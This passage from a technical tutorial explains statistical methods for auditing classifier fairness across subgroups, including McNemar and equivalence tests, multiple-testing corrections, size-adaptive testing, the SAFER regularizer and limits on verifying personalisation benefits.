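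A p-value does not tell us how large the gap is. Newcombe's interval does, by combining the Wilson limits of the two groups. If the measured proportions are p̂₁ and p̂₂, with Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, the interval for the difference runs from

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √[(p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²]

to

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √[(u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²]

Here the measured difference is 94.4% − 40% = 54.4 points. The lower limit is 54.4 − √(20.2² + 36.9²) = 12 points, and the upper limit is 54.4 + √(4.6² + 28.2²) = 83 points. The model probably misses more deaths in the smaller group, but we can't tell from these data whether the gap is modest or enormous.

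### Two classifiers on the same cases

A developer who wants to know whether a subgroup needs its own classifier has a different problem. Both classifiers predict the same people, so their results are not independent, and Fisher's test does not apply. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the cases on which exactly one classifier is right. Suppose a pooled and a separate classifier are tested on the same 40 women:

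| | Separate classifier right | Separate classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier right | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Pooled classifier wrong | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The pooled classifier's accuracy is 87.5% and the separate one's is 72.5%. The 32 women for whom both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which is better. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each of the other 8 women would be equally likely to favour either one. The most common version of the test uses a normal approximation. With b and c as the two counts of disagreements, it calculates

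χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For counts of 7 and 1, χ² is 36/8 = 4.5, which gives p = 0.034. The exact p-value is the probability that 8 coin flips split at least as unevenly as 7 to 1, which is 18/256, or 0.070. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of a 7-to-1 split in this direction, 8/256, leaving 0.039. Fisher's test would give 0.16 if the 40 women were treated as two separate groups of 40, because it doesn't account for how often the classifiers agree.

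Judging whether two models differ in accuracy requires the number of their disagreements as well as the ratio. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example in which only the first model is right in 25 cases and only the second in 15. The resulting χ² is 2.5 and p is 0.11, so even with 40 disagreements, it is uncertain which model is better.

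Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version, which textbooks usually recommend for small samples. They calculated false alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a 5% significance level. The rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for mid-p and 4.3% for the normal approximation. The mid-p rate never exceeded 5%, while the approximation's rate did in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 points. To detect a difference of 25 points with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for mid-p and 42 for the approximation. According to *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, analysts often prefer mid-p in small and moderate samples.

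Comparing McNemar results between subgroups can repeat the mistake of treating a significant result in one subgroup and a nonsignificant result in another as evidence that the two differ. Suppose the pooled classifier is also better for 40 men, where it alone is right in 4 cases and the other classifier alone is right in 2. Its advantage is 15 percentage points for women, which is significant, and 5 points for men, which is not. The difference between these advantages is 10 points with a standard error of 9, so there is little evidence that men and women need different designs. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, recommends testing such differences directly and warns that these tests often have too little power.

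### How many cases it takes

For two groups of n cases each, with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power if

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 80% requires n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 200 cases per group, and about 220 with Fisher's test. The table applies the formula to other sizes, though the approximation is rough for 20 cases.

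| Test cases per group | Power to distinguish 90% from 80% | Accuracy that differs detectably from 90%, at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 54% |
| 50 | 29% | 68% |
| 100 | 52% | 75% |
| 200 | 81% | 80% |
| 500 | 99% | 84% |

With 20 cases per group, the test would miss the difference a fifth of the time even if the classifier were barely over 50% accurate in one group and 90% accurate in the other.

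A larger comparison group reduces the number of subgroup cases needed, but only to a limit. Even if the accuracy everywhere else is known to be exactly 90%, the subgroup still needs about 100 cases to show that an accuracy of 80% is really lower. For sensitivity, the 200 cases in each group must all be positives. At a readmission rate of 9%, that means about 2,200 test patients per group.

The last column of the table is another form of the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap that a test is likely to find given the group sizes. In their simulated audits of 16 diseases, Roy and colleagues measured the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate for 15 attributes, and counted the diseases in which each attribute's gap was significant. The rank correlation between this count and the size of the gap was 0.56, and it rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by its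 minimum detectable value. An attribute with many significant results may therefore have larger groups rather than larger gaps.

### Gaps that appear when there are none

Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. In *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025) simulated a classifier that treats two groups of students identically. They generated true labels, then created predictions by flipping each label with the same probability in both groups. They repeated each design 100 times and recorded the middle 90% of the measured gaps between the small group and everyone else. Choi and colleagues added the AUC in their 2026 article. The true gap is zero in every row.

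| Measure | Small group's size | Positives | Middle 90% of measured gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10 | 30% | −0.105 to 0.187 |
| False positive rate | 500 | 30% | −0.019 to 0.028 |
| False negative rate | 10 | 5% | −0.120 to 0.902 |
| AUC (true value 0.6) | 10 | 10% | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| AUC (true value 0.9) | 10 | 10% | −0.339 to 0.121 |

The extreme values come from one or two people. A group of 10 with 30% positives has about 7 negatives. If the false positive rate elsewhere is 10%, the gap is −0.10 when the group has no false positives and 0.19 when it has two. These are almost exactly the limits in the first row. In a group with one positive, the false negative rate is either 0 or 1, so the gap is about −0.1 or 0.9.

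The last row is lopsided because an AUC cannot exceed 1. When the true value is 0.9, chance can make the small group look much worse than the others but only slightly better. An auditor testing a good classifier will therefore find more large gaps against small groups than in their favour, even if the classifier works equally well for every group.

In their 2025 article, the researchers concluded that class balance and error rate had little effect on the spread of the gaps, but in their 2026 article they concluded that both had an effect. The first conclusion rested partly on a comparison of error rates of 10% and 90%, which happen to give the same standard error because p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both. At an error rate of 50%, the standard error would be 1.7 times as large. In the later article, group size still matters most.

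Both articles also analyse a real model, a logistic regression that predicts whether students at a Portuguese institution will graduate or drop out. The data cover 2,381 women and 1,249 men, with 30% of the students held back for testing. The false positive rate, which is the share of dropouts whom the model predicted would graduate, was 67.9% for women and 61.6% for men, a gap of 6.3 points with a Newcombe interval of −2.8 to 15.3. The AUC was 0.722 for women and 0.69 for men, and the bootstrap interval for the gap was −0.004 to 0.069.

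Neither gap is statistically significant, but the intervals don't rule out a real difference. The model's error rate could be 15 percentage points higher for female dropouts than for male dropouts. The AUC interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling all 3,630 students, including those used to train the model. Resampling only the test students would make the interval about 1.8 times as wide.

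Choi and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when a team cannot collect more data. That is reasonable for groups of this size, but not for a group of ten.

### Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing

Many audits avoid significance tests altogether and flag any gap above a fixed threshold, whatever the group's size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that changes its method when the counts are small. They mainly study statistical parity, which compares how often a classifier makes a favourable prediction, such as approving a loan, in a subgroup and among everyone else. Their Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing works as follows:

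1. Count the favourable and unfavourable predictions in the subgroup and among everyone else. This gives four counts.
2. If all four are at least 30, use a Wald test. Divide the gap between the two favourable rates by its standard error, √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂), and calculate the p-value from the normal distribution.
3. Otherwise, use a Bayesian model. Start with a flat prior, which treats every possible set of four population shares as equally plausible. Combining it with the counts gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set is after seeing the data.
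4. Draw many sets of shares from the posterior, calculate the gap for each, and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as a 95% credible interval.
5. Report a violation if the p-value is below 0.05 or the credible interval excludes zero.

Statisticians call the model in step 3 Dirichlet-multinomial, after the distributions it uses for the shares and for the counts. The flat prior adds one imaginary case to each of the four counts. The same procedure can compare true positive rates, or accuracies if you count right and wrong predictions.

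The Bayesian step helps avoid the overly narrow intervals that the Wald method is known to produce for very small subgroups. Adult, a common benchmark, uses American census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One Adult test set contained only two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other". The classifier predicted a high income for neither, and the Wald and bootstrap intervals for the gap were both −20.4 to −19.2 points. The Bayesian interval was −19.0 to 48.8 points.

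Ferrara and colleagues tried the new test on Adult and on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. They split each dataset at random 20 times, with two-thirds for training, and compared the results with a fixed threshold of 10 points. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the threshold in every split, but the interval for the gap always included zero. In another, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, but the new test found no violation in any of them. In a large Adult subgroup, the gap stayed below the threshold but was significant. In some subgroups, splitting the data differently could still change the new test's result.

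Agreement across the splits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the splits reuse the same people and a test with little power gives consistent results simply by almost never rejecting the null hypothesis. The method also tests whether the gap is exactly zero, so in a large enough group it will flag a gap too small to matter, as the last Adult example shows.

The cut-off of 30 is a rule of thumb, but the results hardly depend on it. Across all Adult subgroups and splits, the method found 1,159 violations when the cut-off was 1, 1,118 when it was 5, and between 1,096 and 1,098 for any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. The extra violations at low cut-offs presumably come from Wald intervals that are too narrow.

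### Minimum group sizes and the flat prior

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how many people in a subgroup must receive a negative prediction before the test can find a disadvantage:

| Negative predictions in the population | Subgroup size | Negatives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

When 90% of the population gets a negative prediction, a subgroup of fewer than 35 people cannot provide statistically significant evidence of a disadvantage, even if the classifier rejects all of them. Ferrara (2026) calls this range of sizes a "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

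The first row is more lenient than an exact test. If the true rate in a subgroup of 10 is 30%, the binomial probability of 6 or more negatives is 4.7%. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows only 2.5% in each direction, so an exact test would require 7 negatives. The first row requires only 6 because, compared with the exact test, its flat prior has the same effect as adding one person with a negative prediction. If the rest of the population is large enough to fix its rate at 30%, the posterior probability that the subgroup's rate is below 30% equals the binomial probability of 7 or more negatives among 11 people, which is 2.2%.

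The one imaginary person that the prior adds matters a lot in a group of 10. When both rates are 30%, the test also reports an advantage if none of the 10 has a negative prediction, which happens 2.8% of the time. The total false alarm rate is therefore 7.6% instead of 5%. The intervals are calibrated for any sample size, as Ferrara and colleagues describe them, but only on average over the prior distribution of rates. The prior matters much less in the last row of the table, where an exact test would require 36 people instead of 35.

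The same issue affects comparisons of accuracy. If a classifier is 90% accurate for everyone else, the Bayesian test flags a subgroup of 10 when the classifier makes three errors on it. But a subgroup whose true accuracy is also 90% has at least three errors 7.0% of the time.

### Showing that two groups are alike

Suppose a classifier rejects 90% of applicants, including all 30 members of one subgroup. Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing cannot find a significant disadvantage here, because with only 30 people even total rejection is not significant. The result is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. Smaller groups pass the test more easily, so an audit that treats non-significant results as evidence of fairness protects the smallest groups least.

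An equivalence test checks whether the accuracy gap between two subgroups is smaller than a margin the analyst chose in advance, such as 5 points. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least that large, so rejecting it is evidence that the gap is smaller. Analysts usually run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. With a 5-point margin, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points.

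For the dropout model, the 90% interval for the gap in false positive rates is roughly −1 to 14 points. The data are therefore inconclusive, showing neither a difference nor equality to within 5 points. Data from very large groups can show both. For example, with 10,000 cases in each group and accuracies of 90% and 89%, the gap is significantly different from zero but clearly smaller than 5 points.

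Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If a classifier is truly 90% accurate in both groups, showing with 80% power that the two accuracies are within 10 points of each other takes about 155 cases per group. A margin of 5 points takes about 620, and a margin of 2 points about 3,900. An analyst who only needs to show that a subgroup is not more than 5 points worse can run one of the two tests, which takes about 450 cases per group. A wider margin also requires fewer cases, but the margin should depend on how much harm the additional errors would do, not on the size of the dataset.

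Medical statisticians are developing similar tests for subgroups in clinical trials. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) proposes one for treatments that delay events such as death. It tests whether the effect in one subgroup, or in each of two subgroups, is within a margin of the effect in the whole population.

Comparing a subgroup with the whole population gives a smaller gap than comparing it with everyone else, because the population includes the subgroup. If a classifier is 80% accurate for women and 90% for men, and half the patients are women, the overall accuracy is 85%. Accuracy for women is then 5 points below the overall figure but 10 points below the figure for men. A margin chosen for comparing a subgroup with everyone else is therefore too wide for comparing it with the whole population, especially when the subgroup is large.

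## What goes wrong when many subgroups are inspected at once?

The tests so far compare two subgroups that the analyst chose in advance. An auditor who splits the data by several attributes usually looks at every subgroup, and the most extreme results get the most attention.

Suppose a classifier is exactly 90% accurate in each of 32 subgroups, and a team tests it on 20 independent cases from each. The table shows the scores to expect.

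| Score | Chance for one subgroup | Expected number among 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.2% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 27.0% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 28.5% | 9.1 |
| 85% | 19.0% | 6.1 |
| 80% | 9.0% | 2.9 |
| 75% or less | 4.3% | 1.4 |

About four subgroups get a perfect score. The chance that at least one scores 75% or less is 1 − 0.9568³², or about 76%. In 74% of such tests, at least one subgroup gets a perfect score and at least one other scores 75% or less. The team will therefore usually see a gap of at least 25 points between its best and worst subgroups, even though the classifier works equally well in all of them.

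Testing each subgroup for significance does not solve the problem. As *TRIAGE* notes, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests at level α is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For 32 tests at the 5% level, this chance is 81%, and the expected number of false alarms is 1.6. The chance is slightly lower in the example because the number of correct answers must be whole, so the test cannot match the 5% level exactly. A one-sided test of whether a subgroup's accuracy is below 90% is significant at 15 or fewer correct answers out of 20. This result has a 4.3% chance if the true accuracy is 90%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is again 76%.

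### Three corrections on one list of p-values

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) discusses a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One set of 15 comparisons, covering deaths, bleeding and other events, gave nine p-values below 0.05. The fourth smallest, 0.0095, was for deaths in hospital. The researchers concluded that one treatment substantially reduced these deaths, but they had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

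There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result.
- Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, then 0.05/13, and stops at the first one that is too large.
- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/15. It finds the largest i that meets its limit and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

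| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep three results, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, including the one for deaths. All the later p-values exceed their limits too.

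Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false alarm, however the tests depend on each other. Holm (1979) proves this for his method in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. Suppose m of the null hypotheses are true. With a probability of at least 95%, all m of their p-values are above 0.05/m. In that case, when the procedure first reaches a true null hypothesis, at least m hypotheses remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/m and the procedure stops without rejecting it.

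Holm's limits are never lower than Bonferroni's, so his method finds everything that Bonferroni's finds and sometimes more. In his example with ten tests, four of the effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni's method detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's does so 57% of the time. But Holm's method cannot make confidence intervals narrower. For all 32 intervals to be right at once with 95% confidence, Bonferroni's method requires each to be a 99.84% interval. The Wilson interval for 18 correct out of 20 then runs from 55% to 99%, instead of 70% to 97%.

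Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. If no subgroup really differs, every significant result is false, so the method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. If some subgroups do differ, it allows more false alarms in exchange for more power. The original proof assumed independent tests. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, later work extended the proof to positively correlated p-values, and a stricter version of the method handles other kinds of dependence.

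All three corrections reduce power. In the 32-subgroup example, a subgroup needs 5 errors in 20 cases to be significant without a correction, and 8 with Bonferroni. For a subgroup with a true accuracy of 70%, Bonferroni lowers the chance of detection from 76% to 23%. Holm also requires 8 errors unless 12 other subgroups have already been flagged. With Benjamini–Hochberg, 7 errors are enough if at least two subgroups have that many, and a subgroup with 70% accuracy makes 7 or more errors 39% of the time.

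The best choice depends on what happens after a subgroup is flagged. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their method for separate decisions about many subgroups, where a few mistakes are tolerable. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* describes it as most suitable for finding candidates that researchers then test more rigorously. Many audits fit this description because their next step is to collect more data on the flagged subgroups. If wrongly flagging even one subgroup would do serious harm, Holm's method is safer. An analyst who only wants to know whether accuracy varies across subgroups can run one joint test, but it doesn't identify which ones differ.

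### Choosing subgroups after seeing the results

These corrections work only if the analyst counts every test. A reader who sees the result for one subgroup and doesn't know about the other 31 can't correct for them.

In the example, the lowest of the 32 scores averages 74%. If the team tests that subgroup again on 20 new cases, its score will average 90%, its true accuracy. A team that retrains its classifier to help the worst subgroup will therefore see an average improvement of 16 points on new cases, even if the retraining did nothing. The highest score tends to fall on new cases for the same reason. In 98% of such tests, at least one subgroup scores 100%, but that subgroup has only a 12% chance of doing so again.

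When true accuracies also vary between subgroups, a score selected for being extreme usually moves only part of the way back to the average on new data. Suppose true accuracies average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 cases per subgroup, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so true differences account for about 36% of the variance in the scores. A subgroup that scores 20 points below average probably has a true accuracy about 7 points below average.

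Analysts can also select subgroups by moving their boundaries. Ten age bands can form 55 continuous age ranges, from single bands to the whole population. If each band has 20 test cases and the true accuracy is 90% throughout, there is a 36% chance that at least one band's measured accuracy is significantly below 90%. Trying the 45 wider ranges raises that chance further, though by less than 45 independent tests would, because the ranges overlap. If the analyst then reports only that the classifier fails "patients aged 50 to 70", readers can't tell that other ranges were tried.

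The simplest precaution is to choose the subgroups and boundaries before looking at the results. For subgroups found by searching, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) suggests splitting the test data, using one part to find suspicious subgroups and the other to test them. However, splitting makes low accuracy harder to detect in small subgroups. If 10 of the 20 cases are left for testing, a subgroup needs at least 4 errors in those 10 for its accuracy to be significantly below 90%, even if it is the only one tested.

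### Searching very many subgroups

The number of subgroups can be far larger than 32. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups for a European audit that combines three yes/no attributes with gender, ethnicity and nationality. With that many tests, the Bonferroni correction would require at least 10 errors in 20 cases to show that a subgroup's accuracy is below 90%. A subgroup with a true accuracy of 70% would have that many errors only 5% of the time.

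In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) allow any number of subgroups, even infinitely many. They use "gerrymandering" to mean gaps that appear only when attributes are combined. Checking more subgroups exposes such gaps, but the search needs a limit. Any imperfect classifier has an accuracy of 0% on the group of people it misclassified. An auditor can always find that group after the fact, but can't learn anything from it about new people. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, and allow only subgroups that can be defined by a fairly simple rule on the protected attributes. In their experiment, the rule was a linear classifier using 18 attributes.

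With this restriction, the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of subgroups. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 subgroups. By a standard probability bound, about 2,100 cases are enough to estimate the share of the population that is both in a given subgroup and misclassified, to within 5 percentage points for all subgroups at once, with 95% confidence. Twenty attributes define over a million subgroups but need only about 3,500 cases. However, the 5-point margin applies to a share of the whole population, not to the error rate within the subgroup, so the estimate is useless for a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the population.

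Kearns and colleagues' definition of fairness uses the same kind of quantity. They mainly compare rates of positive predictions and false positive rates, but the rule also works for accuracy:

subgroup's share of the population × |gap between the subgroup and the population| ≤ γ

The auditor chooses γ. For false positive rates, the share counts only the subgroup's actual negatives. With 32 equally large subgroups and γ = 0.01, the rule permits a gap of up to 32 percentage points. The six Hispanic women over 80 make up 0.12% of the 5,000 hospital patients, so a classifier could be wrong about all of them and still pass. Kearns and colleagues consider some tolerance for small groups statistically unavoidable.

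Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness rules are meant to protect. A group can also be small in the data because researchers sampled too few of its members, not because it is rare. The rule can discourage data collection. Suppose a classifier is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the team collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014), so the same classifier may now fail where it passed before.

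The weighting also discounts small groups more than sampling error requires. If one subgroup is a tenth the size of another, its standard error is about 3.2 times as large, but the rule permits a gap ten times as large.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking instead whether every group reaches some minimum accuracy. Their "optimist" reports the highest minimum that no group's data contradict, while their "pessimist" reports the highest minimum that every group's data support. If the worst of the 32 subgroups scored 75%, their formulas, which ignore multiple testing, would give a minimum of 91% for the optimist and 59% for the pessimist. The true minimum in the example is 90%. The two answers are far apart because each subgroup has only 20 cases.

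### Bounds that hold for all subgroups at once

Cherian and Candès calculate limits that account for the search itself. Their method uses the bootstrap to estimate how far the most misleading subgroup is likely to be from its true value:

1. Measure the gap between each subgroup's performance and a target, such as the overall accuracy.
2. Resample the whole test set and measure all the gaps again.
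3. Calculate how far each gap moved, divide by a scale that depends on the subgroup's size, and record only the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. For each subgroup, multiply this percentile by the subgroup's scale and subtract it from the measured gap. This gives a lower bound on the true gap.

With enough data, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct at once. An auditor can therefore look at all the results before choosing which to report. Estimates for overlapping subgroups vary together when the data are resampled, so the method accounts for dependence that the Bonferroni correction does not use.

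This also makes it safe to move a subgroup's boundaries. In a simulated example, a model used one feature, which ran from 0 to 5, to predict ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked all 1,275 intervals of that feature with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. They could say with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2. An auditor could treat age cut-offs the same way.

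The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In another simulation, with eleven possible cut-offs and a target of 90%, all the bounds held at once in 84% of trials with 100 test cases, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600. Power was also low. With 100 cases, the method confirmed only 15% of the intervals whose error was below a chosen limit, and with 1,600 it confirmed 74%.

Cherian and Candès use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method when the goal is to find problems rather than rule them out. They split 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data by race, sex and age, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, limiting the false discovery rate to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, which points to a disparity by age as well as the well-known one for Black defendants. Among people COMPAS rated high-risk, women, especially those under 25, were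 less likely than average to reoffend.

### Training a model to remove gaps

Some developers try to remove gaps during training by adding a penalty that grows with the differences between subgroups. If the penalty treats every measured gap as real, training on the 32 equally served subgroups would lower accuracy to remove differences that are only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting and proposes a measure and a penalty that account for uncertainty.

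The measure, called the significant excess, is the distance from zero to the confidence interval for a subgroup's gap. If the interval contains zero, the excess is zero. For example, the earlier 54-point gap in sensitivity between two groups of Black women had an interval of 12 to 83 points, so its excess would be 12 points. The gap in false positive rates between male and female students had an interval of −2.8 to 15.3 points, so its excess would be zero. The model's score is the average excess over all subgroups. The paper takes its intervals from Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing and does not correct them for multiple testing, so a few subgroups will contribute to the average by chance.

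The training method is called SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer). It minimises

prediction loss + λ × average over subgroups of [softplus(|gap| − 1.96 × SE) + 0.003 × √Λ]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Softplus is a smooth function, close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the input itself for clearly positive ones. The likelihood-ratio statistic Λ measures the evidence that the subgroup differs from everyone else. SE, an approximate standard error, equals |gap|/√Λ, so the first term becomes active when √Λ exceeds about 1.96.

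This threshold gates the penalty. When a gap is well above the threshold, training reduces the gap as an ordinary penalty would. The pressure to reduce the gap drops to half strength at the threshold and to less than 1% of full strength at 5 points below it. Each training step treats the threshold as fixed, so the model cannot lower its penalty by making the gap look more uncertain.

Yes/no predictions change in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow, so SAFER replaces them with a smooth curve that is steep around the decision threshold. Its small √Λ term has no gate and continues to reduce gaps after the main penalty has faded.

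The main experiments used gaps in true positive rate. The table gives each method's best log-loss on test data (average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) among settings whose mean significant excess was at most half that of an ordinary model. Some subgroups overlap, such as women and women under 25.

| Dataset | Subgroups | Training positives per subgroup | SAFER | Ungated penalty |
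|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 228 | 5 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35 | 36 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 32 | 11 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 12 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS (health insurance) | 71 | 104 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER had the lowest loss on all five datasets, but the difference is large only on Adult. On COMPAS, the ungated penalty narrowly missed the required halving, with an excess of 0.0661 against a limit of 0.0646. These comparisons also don't isolate the gate's effect, because the ungated penalty uses raw probabilities instead of SAFER's smoothed predictions.

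The ablations, which remove one component at a time, are more informative:

- Without smoothing, reducing the excess on Adult to about 0.001 raised the log-loss to 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the full method.
- Without the small ungated term, the excess on COMPAS stayed at about 0.060 under the strongest penalty, compared with 0.018.
- Without the gate, the log-loss on German Credit rose from 0.53 to 0.69 at λ = 20, which is about what a model gets by assigning everyone a probability of 50%. The full method stayed at about 0.53.

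The German Credit result is the best evidence for the gate. An ordinary model had an average of only 0.3 significant gaps on that dataset after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so the version without a gate ruined its predictions to remove gaps that were mostly indistinguishable from noise. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS and did harm on Adult only under stronger penalties. SAFER's advantage on those two datasets therefore seems to come mostly from its other components.

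An artificial dataset shows the overfitting directly. It includes 12 subgroups with about six positive training cases each and a true positive rate 15 points below the reference group's. For models with similar log-loss, the table shows how much each method reduced the average measured gap in these subgroups compared with an ordinary model.

| Method | Test log-loss | Reduction in training data | Reduction in test data |
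|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.457 | 9.8 points | 7.1 points |
| SAFER without the gate | 0.467 | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Ungated penalty | 0.466 | 9.0 points | 3.7 points |

All three methods reduced the gaps by about the same amount in training, but the version without a gate lost most of that improvement on new cases. These are averages over only ten runs, and the results without the gate varied a lot from run to run. The paper reports no statistically significant differences in significant excess between the methods at similar log-loss.

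Like Kearns and colleagues' rule, SAFER's gate can miss a serious gap in a small subgroup. In a further simulation, the same 15-point gap passed the threshold in 9% of subgroups with about five positives, 52% with about 30 and 95% with about 120. The gate also does not correct for multiple testing, so among 32 independent subgroups with no real gaps, one or two would still be likely to pass by chance. All the real datasets were tables with known group membership and at most a few hundred subgroups.

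*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends considering a subgroup below the threshold unresolved rather than fairly treated. If the subgroup is too small for any test, it suggests examining how the model makes its decisions, including which features it uses and how the protected attribute could affect the outcome.

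## How many attributes can be used before no test can verify a benefit to every group?

A medical model that asks for sex, age or HIV status implicitly offers something in return, namely a more accurate prediction for whoever supplies the information. That promise covers every subgroup, so a single subgroup that gains nothing breaks it. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, examine when anyone could check it. They compare a personalised model, which uses the group attributes, with a generic model, which does not. The benefit of personalisation, γ, is the smallest gain that any subgroup gets:

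γ = minimum over subgroups of (personalised accuracy − generic accuracy)

On the Adult data, adding sex, race and immigration status to a logistic regression raised overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points but lowered it for six of the eight subgroups. The largest loss, in a group of 667 non-white men, gives a measured γ of −2.8 points.

### The two hypotheses

A measured γ is subject to sampling error, so an auditor needs a test. It compares two hypotheses:

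- H₀: γ ≤ 0, so at least one subgroup gains nothing or loses.
- H₁: γ ≥ ε, so every subgroup gains at least ε.

The auditor chooses ε, which must be above zero because no finite dataset is enough to distinguish a zero gain from an arbitrarily small one. It should reflect how burdensome the information is to supply, since a patient might reasonably expect a larger gain from having a biopsy than from stating their age. The test's error is the average of how often it confirms a benefit that some subgroup doesn't get and how often it misses a benefit that every subgroup gets. Flipping a coin gives an error of 50%.

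A test can confirm the benefit when the smallest measured gain is at least some cut-off between 0 and ε. Setting the cut-off at ε is simplest but works poorly. If eight subgroups each truly gain exactly ε, each measured gain reaches ε about half the time, and all eight do so in about one in 256 audits, even with more data.

### A limit on every possible test

A minimax lower bound applies to every possible rule, including ones nobody has invented yet. For any rule, there is some pair of populations, one satisfying each hypothesis, for which the rule's error is at least the bound.

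The proof considers whether the personalised model is less accurate by ε in any subgroup, which is about as hard to determine as whether it benefits every subgroup. It compares two populations. In the first, the two models are equally accurate in every subgroup. The second is identical except that the personalised model is worse by ε in one subgroup, picked at random. The auditor does not know which subgroup to examine, and when there are many, several will appear to lose that much accuracy by chance. If datasets from the two populations are nearly indistinguishable, no test can reliably tell which population a dataset came from.

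For d subgroups of m cases each, Monteiro Paes and colleagues obtain

sum of the two error rates ≥ 1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

They apply the bound to an imaginary dataset of 8 billion people, roughly everyone on Earth, with equal subgroups and ε set to one percentage point. The bound is 13% with 18 yes/no attributes and 97% with 19. It rises so sharply because each new attribute halves m, which is in the exponent.

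The main text defines the error as the average of the two rates, but the proof in the supplement bounds their sum. The averages are therefore at least 6% and 49%, and the paper's 50% criterion for an unreliable test corresponds to an average error of 25%. With 19 attributes, the best possible test is still hardly better than guessing at random in the worst case.

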